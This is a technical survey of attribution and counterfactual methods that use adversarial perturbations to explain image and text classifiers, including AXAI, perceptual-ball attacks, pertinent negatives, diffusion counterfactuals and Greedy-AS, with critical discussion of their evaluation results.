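On photographs, an L2 attack alters nearly every pixel. Rahnama and Tseng, in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), leave the attack as it is and clean up the result. Their method, AXAI, has five steps:

1. Run a PGD attack on the image.
2. Subtract the original image to get the change in each pixel.
3. Keep only the pixels with the most extreme changes, meaning the lowest 15% and the highest 15%.
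4. Divide the original image into segments, which are patches of similar colour.
5. For each segment, compute the fraction of its pixels that survived step 3, and output the K segments with the highest fractions.

They chose the 15% threshold by attacking the images again but letting only some pixels change. The table gives the classifier's accuracy after these restricted attacks, so low accuracy means that changing the permitted pixels was enough to fool it.

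| Pixels the attack could change | AlexNet on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 70% of changes | 78% | 88% |
| Outer 30% | 16% | 7% |
| Outer 10% | 45% | 25% |
| Outer 2% | 92% | 80% |

Rahnama and Tseng conclude that the strongly attacked pixels matter to the prediction, but the figures would probably look similar whatever the classifier relied on. If the score were linear in the pixels, an L2 attack would change each pixel in proportion to its weight, so a pixel's share of the total effect would be proportional to the square of its change. If the changes also followed a bell curve around zero, which is close to what they measured, the 30% of pixels changed most would produce about 78% of the effect. The experiment shows that an attack's large changes have more effect than its small ones, which is almost true by definition.

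A single PGD run also does not minimise the size of the change, so AXAI shows where the loss is most sensitive near the image, much as a gradient would. The segments that make this readable come from the colours of the photograph. A whole segment can be highlighted even if only some of its pixels changed much, and the user chooses how many segments appear.

AXAI is faster than LIME and a version of SHAP. On a CPU it took 6.6 seconds per image, compared with 35 for SHAP and 105 for LIME. On a GPU the times were 1.7, 3.8 and 5.8 seconds. Rahnama and Tseng judged the quality of the explanations mainly by looking at examples. In one example, AXAI highlighted the first and last sounds of the word "right", which a speech classifier had recognised. They find this reasonable because the nearest competing class was "five", which has a similar vowel but different consonants. This makes the explanation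 plausible but does not test whether it is faithful.

### Keeping the attack on the perceptual ball

In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2021), Elliott, Law and Russell modify the attack itself. They first ask why the smallest change that stops a network from classifying an image as a bird isn't concentrated on the bird, and consider two explanations from earlier research.

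One reason a tiny change can flip a prediction is that images have very many inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and if each moves by an invisible amount in the direction that lowers the score, the effects add up. This happens even in a linear classifier. Another reason is that deep networks can amplify a change. If each of 19 layers enlarged a change by 50%, the change would be about 2,200 times larger at the output. Researchers call this exploding gradients, and an attack can search for the directions in which the amplification is greatest.

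Elliott and colleagues block the second route by penalising changes in the network's internal activations, which are the values its intermediate layers compute. Write M(x′) for the margin, meaning the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, and C_l(x′) for the activations of layer l. The attack minimises

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σ_l ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖²

The target T is negative, so the first term pushes the image into another class. The middle term, a perceptual loss, is equivalent to restricting the search to images whose activations stay within some distance of the original's. This region is the perceptual ball of the title. The last term keeps the pixels close to the original. The method then squares the change in each pixel, averages over the colour channels, and blurs the result to produce a heat map.

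The penalty makes the change concentrate more on objects. In a test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, Elliott and colleagues drew a box around the largest highlighted area and counted an error if it overlapped too little with a box that a person had drawn around the object. The ordinary attack had an error rate of 46%. With the penalty this fell to 43%, and multiplying the map by the gradient reduced it to 41%, the lowest of all the methods compared. Grad-CAM, a widely used method that builds a coarse heat map from a network's last convolutional layer, had an error rate of 48%. The gains are modest and may be slightly overstated, because Elliott and colleagues seem to have used 1,000 of the same photographs to choose which layers to penalise.

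As with the car on the road, such a test rewards plausibility. The insertion and deletion tests are more relevant to faithfulness:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack without the penalty | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Attack with the penalty | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Attack without the penalty, blurred | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Attack with the penalty, blurred | 0.11 | 0.62 |
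| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.12 | 0.65 |

At equal blur, the penalty improves both the deletion and insertion scores, so on this evidence it makes the map more faithful as well as more plausible. Without blurring, the map is the best of those tested on deletion but well behind on insertion. With blurring, it roughly equals Grad-CAM. These tests have the weaknesses of all removal tests, and the deletion test replaced removed pixels with mid-grey.

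The penalty comes from the classifier's own activations, so no other model contributes to the explanation. Using it still involves a judgement, because the amplification it suppresses is a real property of the network, and a network whose prediction flips when a perturbation exploits that amplification is in some sense relying on very little. Elliott and colleagues treat such flips as failures to exclude. That seems right for explaining how the network recognises birds, but wrong for studying how easily it fails.

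The altered images still look the same as the originals. Elliott and colleagues think this is because many small changes can still add up to flip the prediction. A user therefore learns where the network is sensitive but not what would have to be different there.

### What has to be present and what has to be absent

A doctor may explain a diagnosis of flu by noting that the patient has a cough and a fever but no chills, which would have suggested pneumonia. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) explain neural network predictions in the same way, using two terms borrowed from medicine. A pertinent positive is a minimal set of features whose presence is enough for the prediction. A pertinent negative is a minimal set of absent features that would change the prediction if they appeared.

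Finding a pertinent negative is an attack that may only add to the input. For an input x with predicted class t, it minimises

c · max{score of t − best other score, −κ} + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖(x + δ) − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The scores are computed for the altered input x + δ, and κ sets the margin by which the new class must have the highest score. The next two terms keep the change small and limited to a few features. AE is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress typical inputs and reconstruct them. It reconstructs unusual inputs badly, so the last term penalises changes that make x + δ unlike the training data.

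For a pertinent positive, δ is the part of the input to keep. The method feeds the network δ alone, and reverses the first term so that t has to stay ahead:

c · max{best other score − score of t, −κ} + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂²

The output has the form "this is a 3 because these pixels are present and those are absent". For one handwritten 3, the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 5. For one handwritten 4, it is a line that would close the top and make it a 9.

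Dhurandhar and colleagues also used the method on a company's invoices, which a network had classified as low, medium or high risk. One medium-risk invoice came from a registered vendor but was for a risky type of goods, and the pertinent negative was that the vendor did not appear on lists of forbidden parties. Experts reviewed 45 invoices and accepted about 90% of the pertinent positives and 95% of the pertinent negatives, compared with 87% of LIME's explanations. The lead over LIME is roughly two invoices, and the experts assessed only whether the explanations made sense to them.

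A third experiment, on brain scans, illustrates why agreement with experts is not enough. The network distinguished people with autism from others with about 61% accuracy, when guessing would give about 50%. Its explanations for ten people nevertheless matched published findings about which brain networks autism affects. The network might have learned something real but weak, but it is still odd to credit the explanations with capturing the biology when the model they explain does so badly.

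Dhurandhar and colleagues report that the pertinent positives kept the class, and the pertinent negatives changed it, in 100% of cases on all three datasets. Because the search selects changes that meet these conditions, this result shows only that the optimisation worked.

The method needs a baseline value. Black works for white digits on a black background, but for colour images the paper suggests the most common pixel value, which brings back the problem of the black dog. A pertinent positive is also sufficient only when all other features have the baseline value, so the prediction may change if they take different ones. Pertinent negatives help most when two classes are close, like flu and pneumonia, because the list of things whose presence would turn a microwave into an aeroplane is too long to be useful.

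The autoencoder makes these explanations easier to read, but it changes what they contain. Dhurandhar and colleagues ran the digit experiments with and without it. The pertinent positives found with the autoencoder included all the pixels found without it, plus others, at the same level of confidence. In one image of a 2, a small piece of the tail was enough for the classifier. With the autoencoder, the explanation showed a much thicker tail and more of the curve, which looks more like a 2. The classifier did not need those extra pixels, so they are in the explanation only because of the autoencoder.

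### Counterfactual images from diffusion models

A diffusion model imposes the same constraint more strongly. It is a network trained to remove noise from images, and it can generate realistic pictures by starting from pure noise and denoising repeatedly. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME was the first method to use a diffusion model for visual counterfactuals. It steers the denoising with the gradients of the classifier under study.

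Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, use the diffusion model as a filter in front of the classifier and then run an ordinary attack through it. Their method, ACE, minimises

L(F(x′), y′) + λ d(x′, x)

where L is the classifier's loss for the target class y′, d is an L1 or L2 distance, and F is the filter. The procedure is as follows:

1. Add a little noise to the current image and let the diffusion model remove it. In one set of face experiments this used 5 noise steps out of 50.
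2. Compute the classifier's loss on the cleaned image.
3. Pass the gradient back through the denoising steps to the image, and update the image with PGD. Repeat these three steps 50 times.
4. Mark the areas that changed most. Restore the original everywhere else, and use the diffusion model to blend the two.

The filter removes the fine noise that a normal attack adds, so only changes that survive denoising can lower the loss. A user sees changes such as a smile appearing or a forehead wrinkling. On faces, with one of the distance settings, the classifier assigned the final images to the target class more than 99% of the time for both "smile" and "age". On street scenes, where the classifier predicts whether a car should drive on or slow down, the rate was 99.9%.

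Results were weaker on ImageNet, where a classifier may use many cues, including the background. The success rate was 47% with the L1 distance and 81% with L2 for zebras and sorrel horses, and 77% and 95% for cheetahs and cougars. Jeanneret and colleagues consider such classes an open challenge and doubt that it makes sense to choose a target class without knowing which targets are reasonable.

The best evidence that these images reveal something about the classifier comes from photographs that the diffusion model did not generate. Many of the counterfactuals that turned a young face old included a frown. Jeanneret and colleagues photographed one person with and without a frown in the same setting, and the frown changed the classifier's prediction from young to old. The counterfactuals for "smile" often had high cheekbones and red cheeks. The classifier wrongly predicted a smile in a real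 photograph of an unsmiling person with high cheekbones, and red make-up increased its confidence. In both cases, the counterfactuals led to a prediction about new photographs that could have failed, though two demonstrations don't measure how often the explanations are right.

### What comes from the generator

A generator can make a counterfactual misleading because it affects which changes can appear. Suppose a classifier recognises old people only by grey hair, but grey hair and wrinkles nearly always occur together in the generator's training photographs. A counterfactual that turns a young face old may then show both, because the generator has learned to produce them together. The image flips the prediction and is easy to understand, but a viewer will wrongly conclude that the classifier uses wrinkles.

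In ACE, for example, the denoising altered people's hair when the attack was meant to change their smiles. The restoring step is meant to remove such edits, and the final images still flipped the "smile" classifier 99.9% of the time, so the removed edits were not necessary for the flip. But the step selects which edits to keep by their size, and a large edit does not always affect the classifier's output.

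A generator can also hide faint patterns like those in the relabelling experiment by filtering out fine detail. The changes that remain can still be surprising. In the street scenes, ACE sometimes flipped the decision by adding traffic-light colours to buildings.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field has paid too much attention to image quality and to making the change small. A rough image that correctly shows what the classifier uses is more useful than a beautiful one that does not. The paper also points out that a classifier's output can vary erratically even among realistic images, so the smallest realistic change that flips the prediction may exploit a local irregularity, as static-like noise does. DiME, ACE and most of their successors have no protection against this.

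Their own method, SCE, trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradients until the original classifier's prediction flips. It also blocks edits it has already used, so a second counterfactual has to change a different feature. If the first removes a man's bow tie, the next might remove his hat. This addresses the complaint that a single counterfactual leaves out other reasons. The drawback is that SCE relies on another surrogate, which influences the direction of the change even though the flip is tested on the original classifier.

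Some other methods also use a second model. *DocVCE* (2025), which applies diffusion counterfactuals to scanned documents, describes an earlier technique that combines the gradients of the classifier being explained with those of another classifier that resists adversarial attacks. This avoids edits that look like static, but part of the edit reflects what the other classifier responds to.

More recent work focuses on confining the edit to parts of the image. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to choose which areas may change, and needs no additional training. *FiRe* explains that fixed areas are a problem because the evidence the classifier responds to can move as the image changes. It also notes that some faster methods estimate the finished image from a partly denoised one, and that errors in this estimate can make the classifier's gradients unstable. An edit that stays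 where the classifier's gradients are large is easier to attribute to the classifier, although the generator still determines what appears there.

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, build the classifier into the diffusion model. They say existing methods are fragile because they depend on a separate classifier that has to work on noisy images. Their model classifies images through a layer of named concepts, and a user can switch a concept on or off and see the image change. The method explains only classifiers built this way, so it can't be used on a classifier already in use that was built another way.

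## Ranking features by the size of attack they need

A single altered image or record shows one way to cross the decision boundary. Hsieh and colleagues instead record only how large a perturbation must be to change the prediction, regardless of what it looks like. They repeat the attack with different features held fixed to measure how much each group of features matters. They use this measurement to grade explanations from any method and to build new ones, without a generator, an autoencoder or a baseline.

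### Attacks confined to some of the features

Let S be a set of features. Robustness-S is the size of the smallest flipping change when only the features in S may change:

Robustness-S = min ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and δᵢ = 0 for every feature i outside S

An explanation picks out a set R of relevant features and leaves the rest. Attacking the two parts separately gives two criteria:

- **Robustness-R** is the size of attack needed when only the relevant features may change. Lower is better.
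- **Robustness-rest** is the size of attack needed when the relevant features are locked and everything else may change. Higher is better.

Hsieh and colleagues base Robustness-rest on the assumption that once the important features are fixed, changes to the others have less influence on the prediction. They base Robustness-R on the assumption that even small changes to the important features can easily alter the prediction. In their conference slides, they connect a low Robustness-R with features that are necessary for the prediction, and a high Robustness-rest with features that are sufficient for it.

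The loan applicant who scores 10 under the model 4a + 3b, with a threshold of 0, shows how this works under L2:

| Features that may change | Smallest change (a, b) | Robustness-S |
|---|---|---|
| Income (a) only | (−2.5, 0) | 2.5 |
| Tenure (b) only | (0, −3.33) | 3.33 |
| Both | (−1.6, −1.2) | 2 |

Each value is the score divided by the length of the weight vector for the features in S, which gives 10/4, 10/3 and 10/5. If an explanation consists of income alone, Robustness-R is 2.5 and Robustness-rest is 3.33. If it consists of tenure alone, the two numbers swap. Both criteria therefore rank income above tenure, as the gradient does. The ranking still depends on the units, because measuring tenure in decades would reverse it. This is less of a problem for images, because all pixels share a unit.

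In a linear model under L2, the two criteria always agree, because

1/(Robustness-R)² + 1/(Robustness-rest)² = 1/(Robustness-all)²

where Robustness-all lets every feature change. Here 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. The right-hand side is the same whatever the explanation picks, so the set with the lowest Robustness-R also has the highest Robustness-rest.

In other models the criteria can disagree completely. Suppose a lender approves anyone with enough income or enough savings, and an applicant has plenty of both. If an explanation picks only income, Robustness-rest is infinite, because no change to her savings can reverse the approval while her income stays fixed. But Robustness-R is also infinite, because her savings would still get her the loan if her income fell to nothing. Her income is therefore sufficient for approval but not necessary. For the earlier lender, who requires both an age over 25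 and an income over £30,000, income is necessary but not sufficient. A small drop in income reverses the approval, but so can a change in age while income stays fixed.

The savings example also contradicts the assumption behind Robustness-R, because the model relies on income, yet no change to income alone can flip the prediction. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, raise a similar problem for images. A pixel can strongly affect the output even though other parts of the image contain the same information, and a pixel with a small gradient may still be needed to preserve the prediction. They search instead for the smallest region that keeps the output unchanged when distorted and blurred copies of the same picture replace everything else. This tests sufficiency directly, but it again requires choosing a filler.

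Robustness-R can also be misleadingly low when an attack exploits a quirk of the network rather than the evidence it uses to recognise the object. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) objects more generally that nobody can guarantee perturbed inputs stay within the model's distribution. This objection applies even to small attacks, because they search for directions in which the model behaves unusually.

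### Estimating the attack size

Hsieh and colleagues estimate Robustness-S with the same PGD attack and binary search they use for an unrestricted change, but they reset the locked features to their original values after every step.

Because PGD may miss the smallest change, both estimates can be too high. Overestimating Robustness-R makes an explanation look worse than it is, while overestimating Robustness-rest makes it look better, because the value is high whether the attack is weak or the prediction is hard to change. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) criticises attack-based explanations partly for this reason and proposes an alternative that uses a verifier.

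### Greedy and Greedy-AS

One way to build an explanation is to find the set of K features with the lowest Robustness-R or the highest Robustness-rest, but there are too many sets to try them all. Even for a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, the number of sets of 100 pixels has more than a hundred digits.

The simplest shortcut, which Hsieh and colleagues call Greedy, starts with no features and adds one at a time. At each step it tries every remaining feature and keeps the one that improves the criterion most. It ranks features by the order in which it adds them.

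Greedy misses features that matter only in combination. Suppose the lender who accepts income or savings also records age, which the model ignores, and the applicant loses the loan only if her income falls by 3 and her savings fall by 4. An attack on both has size 5. Attacks on income, savings or age alone all fail, so the three features tie when Greedy picks its first one to minimise Robustness-R. The same thing probably happens with images, since most pixels can't flip a prediction by themselves.

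Greedy-AS (the letters stand for "aggregation score") judges each feature by its effect in the company of others:

1. Start with an empty relevant set R.
2. Draw random subsets of the features not yet chosen. For each subset S, measure the criterion with R and S together as the relevant set.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts these measurements from which features were in each subset.
4. Add the features with the best coefficients to R. These are the lowest coefficients when the aim is to minimise Robustness-R, and the highest when it is to maximise Robustness-rest.
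5. Repeat from step 2 until R is large enough.

The regression finds the weights w and constant c that minimise

Σ (w·b(S) + c − v(R ∪ S))²

where b(S) is a list of ones and zeros marking the members of S, and v is the measured criterion. In the experiments, each regression used 5,000 random subsets, and each round added 5% of the features.

If the first regression used every possible subset, its coefficients would be the features' Banzhaf values. John Banzhaf proposed this measure of voting power in 1964. A member's Banzhaf value is the average change in a group's result when that member joins, taken over all possible groups of the other members.

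In the lending example, suppose a failed attack counts as size 10. Income can join four groups: no other features, savings, age, or savings and age. It lowers the attack size from 10 to 5 in the two groups that contain savings and makes no difference in the other two, so its Banzhaf value is −2.5. Savings also gets −2.5, and age gets 0. Greedy-AS would therefore pick income and savings, which tie with age under Greedy.

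Hsieh and colleagues compared Greedy-AS with Greedy and with a version that runs the regression only once. The scores are areas under a curve, which summarise the criterion over relevant sets of different sizes:

| Method | MNIST, Robustness-rest (higher is better) | MNIST, Robustness-R (lower is better) | ImageNet, Robustness-rest | ImageNet, Robustness-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 83.57 | 171.56 | 21.16 | 58.45 |
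| One regression | 86.37 | 83.59 | 24.54 | 47.07 |
| Greedy-AS | 98.01 | 82.81 | 31.62 | 43.97 |

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a single regression accounts for nearly all of the gain in Robustness-R. Repeating the regression matters much more for Robustness-rest. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that this is because later rounds concentrate on how features interact with the most important ones, whereas a single regression gives all combinations equal weight.

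The method is slow. Choosing the top 20% of pixels took 13.6 seconds for an MNIST image and 136 seconds for an ImageNet photograph, compared with 0.005 and 0.024 seconds for the gradient. Even the ImageNet time looks too short for the settings in the paper. Four rounds of 5,000 subsets with 100 PGD steps each would need two million gradient computations, or about 15,000 a second, before counting the binary search. A ResNet could not run nearly that fast on the graphics card used, so the ImageNet runs probably used less demanding settings.

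Others have found the method slower. Fel and colleagues say it takes over 50,000 attacks per explanation. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Robustness* that neither Greedy-AS nor the Robustness-R measurement finished within hours until they reduced the number of samples, and that they could not use either on 224 by 224 pixel chest X-rays.

### Why one class and not another

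With a targeted attack, the same approach can explain why a model chose class A over class B. Robustness-S measures the smallest change to the features in S alone that makes the model predict class B, and Greedy-AS can use this measure to rank features.

For a handwritten 7, the explanation of why it isn't a 9 highlights the upper left, where extra ink would close the loop of a 9. The explanation of why it isn't a 2 highlights the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would complete a 2. These areas are black in the original image, so an explanation with a black baseline would assign them no importance.

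Hsieh and colleagues also explain why a network classifies a handwritten 2 as a 2 rather than a 0, and rather than a 7. Their explanation changes a great deal between the two targets, while the one from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the score back through the network one layer at a time, hardly changes. This is useful evidence that their explanation depends on the target class, although it comes from a few displayed images and not from a measurement across the dataset.

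Unlike the method of Dhurandhar and colleagues, Greedy-AS finds absent features without a baseline. However, it gives less information, because its ranking shows which pixels an attack would use but not whether the attack would lighten or darken them. The direction is obvious for a digit but often isn't for a photograph.

### How other explanations score

Hsieh and colleagues tested their criteria on three classifiers: a convolutional network for MNIST with 99% accuracy, a ResNet for ImageNet, and a recurrent network that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics with 71% accuracy. They used L2 distance and 100 random examples from each dataset. The text classifier represents each word as a list of numbers. The attack changes those numbers, so the altered input need not correspond to any real words.

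Besides the gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP, they included expected gradients, which resembles integrated gradients but averages over many baselines, and leave-one-out, which replaces one feature at a time with a baseline. They also included a method that searches for a mask over the image that changes the prediction, and they adapted Wachter's counterfactuals to limit how many features could change.

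| Explanation | MNIST, rest (higher) | MNIST, R (lower) | ImageNet, rest (higher) | ImageNet, R (lower) | Yahoo!, rest (higher) | Yahoo!, R (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 98.01 | 82.81 | 31.62 | 43.97 | 2.13 | 2.41 |
| Expected gradients | 93.24 | 91.05 | 26.88 | 48.82 | 1.96 | 2.99 |
| Gradient | 88.00 | 91.72 | 27.13 | 45.53 | 1.97 | 2.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 85.98 | 91.97 | 26.01 | 46.28 | 1.86 | 3.14 |
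| Counterfactual | 69.88 | 102.81 | 27.12 | 46.10 | 1.95 | 2.96 |
| SHAP | 75.48 | 101.49 | 18.25 | 60.02 | 1.81 | 3.34 |
| Leave-one-out | 74.14 | 104.38 | 22.29 | 58.46 | 1.74 | 4.04 |
| Mask | 78.58 | 176.61 | 21.56 | 158.01 | – | – |
| Random order | 64.44 | 193.75 | 17.98 | 56.11 | 1.71 | 7.64 |

The image scores are easier to understand as average attack sizes. Dividing each area by 40 gives the average, because the experiments used relevant sets containing 5% to 45% of the features and the slides by Hsieh and colleagues plot such curves against percentages. On MNIST, an attacker who cannot change the pixels picked by Greedy-AS needs an average change of about 2.45, compared with 2.20 when the gradient picks the locked pixels and 1.61 when they are random. When only the chosen pixels may change, the averages are 2.07 for Greedy-AS, 2.29 for the gradient and 4.84 for random pixels.

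Greedy-AS has the best score in every column, which shows that the search works. This is weak evidence that its explanations are more faithful, because the same attack was used to choose the features and to score them. Its lead is also small in places, and on ImageNet its Robustness-R was not statistically significantly different from that of the gradient or the counterfactual method. The significance tests leave out expected gradients, the method with the closest score on MNIST.

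The plain gradient does surprisingly well for such a simple method. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that it benefits from having no baseline. A more direct reason is that, under the formula for linear models, the features with the steepest slopes are the best set of any size. Greedy-AS's margin over the gradient therefore partly reflects how much the network curves.

Three established methods did worse than a random order on Robustness-R for ImageNet, and the mask did much worse. These methods may miss what the network uses, but the criterion may also favor random selection. Randomly scattered pixels include a share of whatever an attack can exploit anywhere in the picture, while a compact region on the object may contain less of it. If part of what the attack exploits is a quirk, a method can score worse than random selection and still correctly show where the network found its evidence.

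Kiourti and colleagues object that Robustness-R depends heavily on the network. They compared well-trained and badly trained versions of the same networks and found that Robustness-R differed greatly between them for the same attribution methods. They want a measure of an attribution's stability that doesn't depend on how easily the network can be fooled, but Hsieh and colleagues proposed the criterion for a different purpose. The objection rules out comparing raw scores between networks, but doesn't affect comparisons between explanations of the same network, such as those in the table. Dividing each score by Robustness-all would be a simple partial correction.

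### Insertion and deletion

A fairer test of Greedy-AS uses criteria that it does not optimise. Hsieh and colleagues ran the insertion and deletion tests with random values as the filler:

| Explanation | MNIST, insertion (higher) | MNIST, deletion (lower) | ImageNet, insertion (higher) | ImageNet, deletion (lower) | Yahoo!, insertion (higher) | Yahoo!, deletion (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
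| Greedy-AS | 270.75 | 94.24 | 183.66 | 219.52 | 0.21 | 1.56 |
| Expected gradients | 228.64 | 113.21 | 150.81 | 244.88 | 0.20 | 2.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 177.12 | 150.90 | 109.94 | 256.51 | 0.06 | 2.96 |
| Gradient | 174.18 | 153.58 | 86.16 | 276.78 | 0.06 | 2.57 |
| SHAP | 125.93 | 213.32 | 28.06 | 143.27 | 0.07 | 2.23 |

Greedy-AS scores best on every test except ImageNet deletion, where SHAP does far better. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP won there by picking pixels that are easy to exploit but meaningless, because its ImageNet maps look noisy and earlier researchers had found that deletion rewards such pixels. They may be right, but their own criterion, Robustness-R, also rewards pixels for being easy to exploit, and a noisy map can still be faithful.

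Greedy-AS's lead also depends on the filler. With black as the filler on MNIST, it ranked fourth of nine methods on insertion, scoring 502.32 against 802.57 for integrated gradients, and sixth on deletion, scoring 252.44 against 66.36 for SHAP. With each of four brighter fillers, it ranked first on insertion and first or second on deletion. On ImageNet, it ranked third or better with all five constant fillers.

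Greedy-AS does poorly with a black filler partly because it often selects black background pixels, which the filler leaves unchanged, so the test doesn't count them in its favour. The effect is larger for the adapted counterfactual method. On MNIST deletion, it was the worst of the nine methods with a black filler, scoring 840.78, but the best with mid-grey, light grey and white, scoring between 89 and 102. It probably selects mostly places where a stroke would have to appear.

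Hsieh and colleagues also argue that their explanations should do well on the insertion and deletion scores, because optimising their two criteria roughly amounts to optimising a lower bound on those scores. An adversarial perturbation is the worst-case perturbation, so a prediction that withstands an attack on the irrelevant features should also withstand their removal.

This holds only for removals that stay within the attack's radius. Suppose 20% of an MNIST image's pixels are kept and the other 627 are replaced by random values between 0 and 1. Each replaced pixel that was black or white changes by a root-mean-square average of 0.58, so the whole image moves a distance of about 14. The average Robustness-rest for Greedy-AS on MNIST is 2.45. Even if that number were a proven guarantee, it would not cover a removal nearly six times as large.

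The loan model shows the same gap. With income locked, Robustness-rest is 3.33. Setting tenure to a baseline of 0 changes it by 2, which is within that radius, so the applicant still qualifies. A baseline of −4 changes it by 6, which is outside the radius, and she no longer qualifies. Even within the radius, the guarantee covers only the class, while the insertion test measures the score. Setting tenure to 0 cuts her score from 10 to 4 without changing the decision.

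For deletion, the worst attack on the relevant features gives only a lower bound on the score after deleting them, provided that the deletion stays within the radius. A good explanation should have a low deletion score, and a low lower bound does not guarantee one. In the loan example, lowering income by 2.5 brings the applicant to the threshold. But if a removal test replaced her income of 1 with a baseline of 4, her score would rise from 10 to 22.

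So any link between the two kinds of test has to come from experiments, and these disagree. Fel and colleagues tested Greedy-AS again, on different networks, also with a random filler. The scores below use another scale, so only comparisons within a column mean anything:

| Explanation | MNIST, R (lower) | MNIST, insertion (higher) | MNIST, deletion (lower) | ImageNet, R (lower) | ImageNet, insertion (higher) | ImageNet, deletion (lower) |
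|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 0.061 | 0.497 | 0.260 | 0.612 | 0.047 | 0.088 |
| Gradient | 0.071 | 0.633 | 0.193 | 0.769 | 0.126 | 0.057 |

Greedy-AS again had the best Robustness-R, but it had the worst insertion and deletion scores on MNIST and the worst insertion score on ImageNet. Fel and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and their MNIST network was fully connected, while the original was convolutional. Still, a real bound would hold for both networks. For text models, *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (2021) reports that explanations that do well on removal tests might not do well on robustness tests. It is safer to treat the two kinds of test as measuring different things.

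### Randomised weights, small input changes and human judgement

Hsieh and colleagues ran a version of the randomisation check by Adebayo and colleagues. They replaced the weights of the network's last layer with random values and measured the correlation between the feature rankings before and after. A lower correlation is better. Greedy-AS scored 0.18, compared with 0.30 for both the gradient and integrated gradients and 0.49 for leave-one-out. SHAP (0.11) and the mask (0.17) did better than Greedy-AS. The check was mild, because all the earlier layers kept their trained weights.

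Another test measured how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. It took the top 20% of pixels on MNIST, changed the image by up to 0.1, and recorded the largest share of those pixels that dropped out of the top 20%. This share was 61% for Greedy-AS, higher than for any other method except random selection (85%), and lowest for expected gradients (20%).

Hsieh and colleagues think the network probably causes the instability, since an explanation that follows the decision boundary closely will change wherever the boundary is irregular. The method may also contribute, because Greedy-AS estimates its coefficients from random subsets and could select different pixels in two runs on the same image. They don't report running it twice on an unchanged image, which would show how much of the 61% is due to sampling. Whatever the cause, a user who explains two nearly identical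 images may get quite different maps.

They also ran a user study on the text classifier with 30 sentences and 30 people who had a background in computer science. Participants marked the five to seven words in each sentence that were most relevant to its correct topic, and the words marked most often became the reference answer. Greedy-AS agreed with this reference best overall, with a mean average precision of 0.76, compared with 0.73 for expected gradients, 0.71 for the gradient and 0.25 for random selection. For the top-ranked word alone, Greedy-AS scored 0.83, below the 0.90 for expected gradients and the 0.93 for Anchor, a method that looks for words that keep a prediction unchanged.

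Hsieh and colleagues count this as extra evidence that Greedy-AS finds the features responsible for the prediction, provided people can correctly pick out the words the model used. But the study measured plausibility, because participants marked words for the correct topic without reference to the model's prediction. The classifier gets 29% of its test questions wrong, and for those questions a faithful explanation might well highlight words that no participant would choose.

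## Attributing a prediction along the path to the decision boundary

An adversarial attack yields both a perturbation size and a point on the other side of the decision boundary. Several attribution methods use that point to improve on integrated gradients, a popular method that adds up the model's gradients between the input and a baseline, such as a black image. The results of integrated gradients depend on which baseline the user chooses, so these methods add up the gradients between the input and the boundary instead.

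### Integrated gradients and its baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to fix a fault in the plain gradient. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. For an input where the feature is 2, the gradient is zero and the feature gets no credit, although the score would be 0 without it. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

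IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ over the points x′ + t(x − x′), for t from 0 to 1

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the feature gets credit for the full one-point change in the output. For a real network, a program averages the gradient at 20 to 300 evenly spaced points along the path.

The method satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in score between the input and the baseline. It also satisfies symmetry, which means that two features with interchangeable roles in the model get equal attributions if they have equal values in the input and in the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line guarantees symmetry. Properties like these narrow the choice of method but don't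 establish faithfulness. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, call them necessary but warn that they may not be enough to produce a meaningful explanation.

The baseline is supposed to represent an absence of evidence, and for images Sundararajan and colleagues recommend black. But the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is then zero for every black pixel, so the black pixels of a black dog get no attribution. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) compared black and white baselines on photographs of dogs. More attribution fell on the dog when the baseline was the opposite colour to the dog, and it shifted to the background when the baseline was the same colour.

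### Why the gradient at the input can miss the boundary

Wang and colleagues think an explanation of a classification should describe the decision boundary. In a linear model the boundary is flat, and the vector perpendicular to it, called the normal vector, shows exactly how the model separates the classes. The gradient points in that direction at every input.

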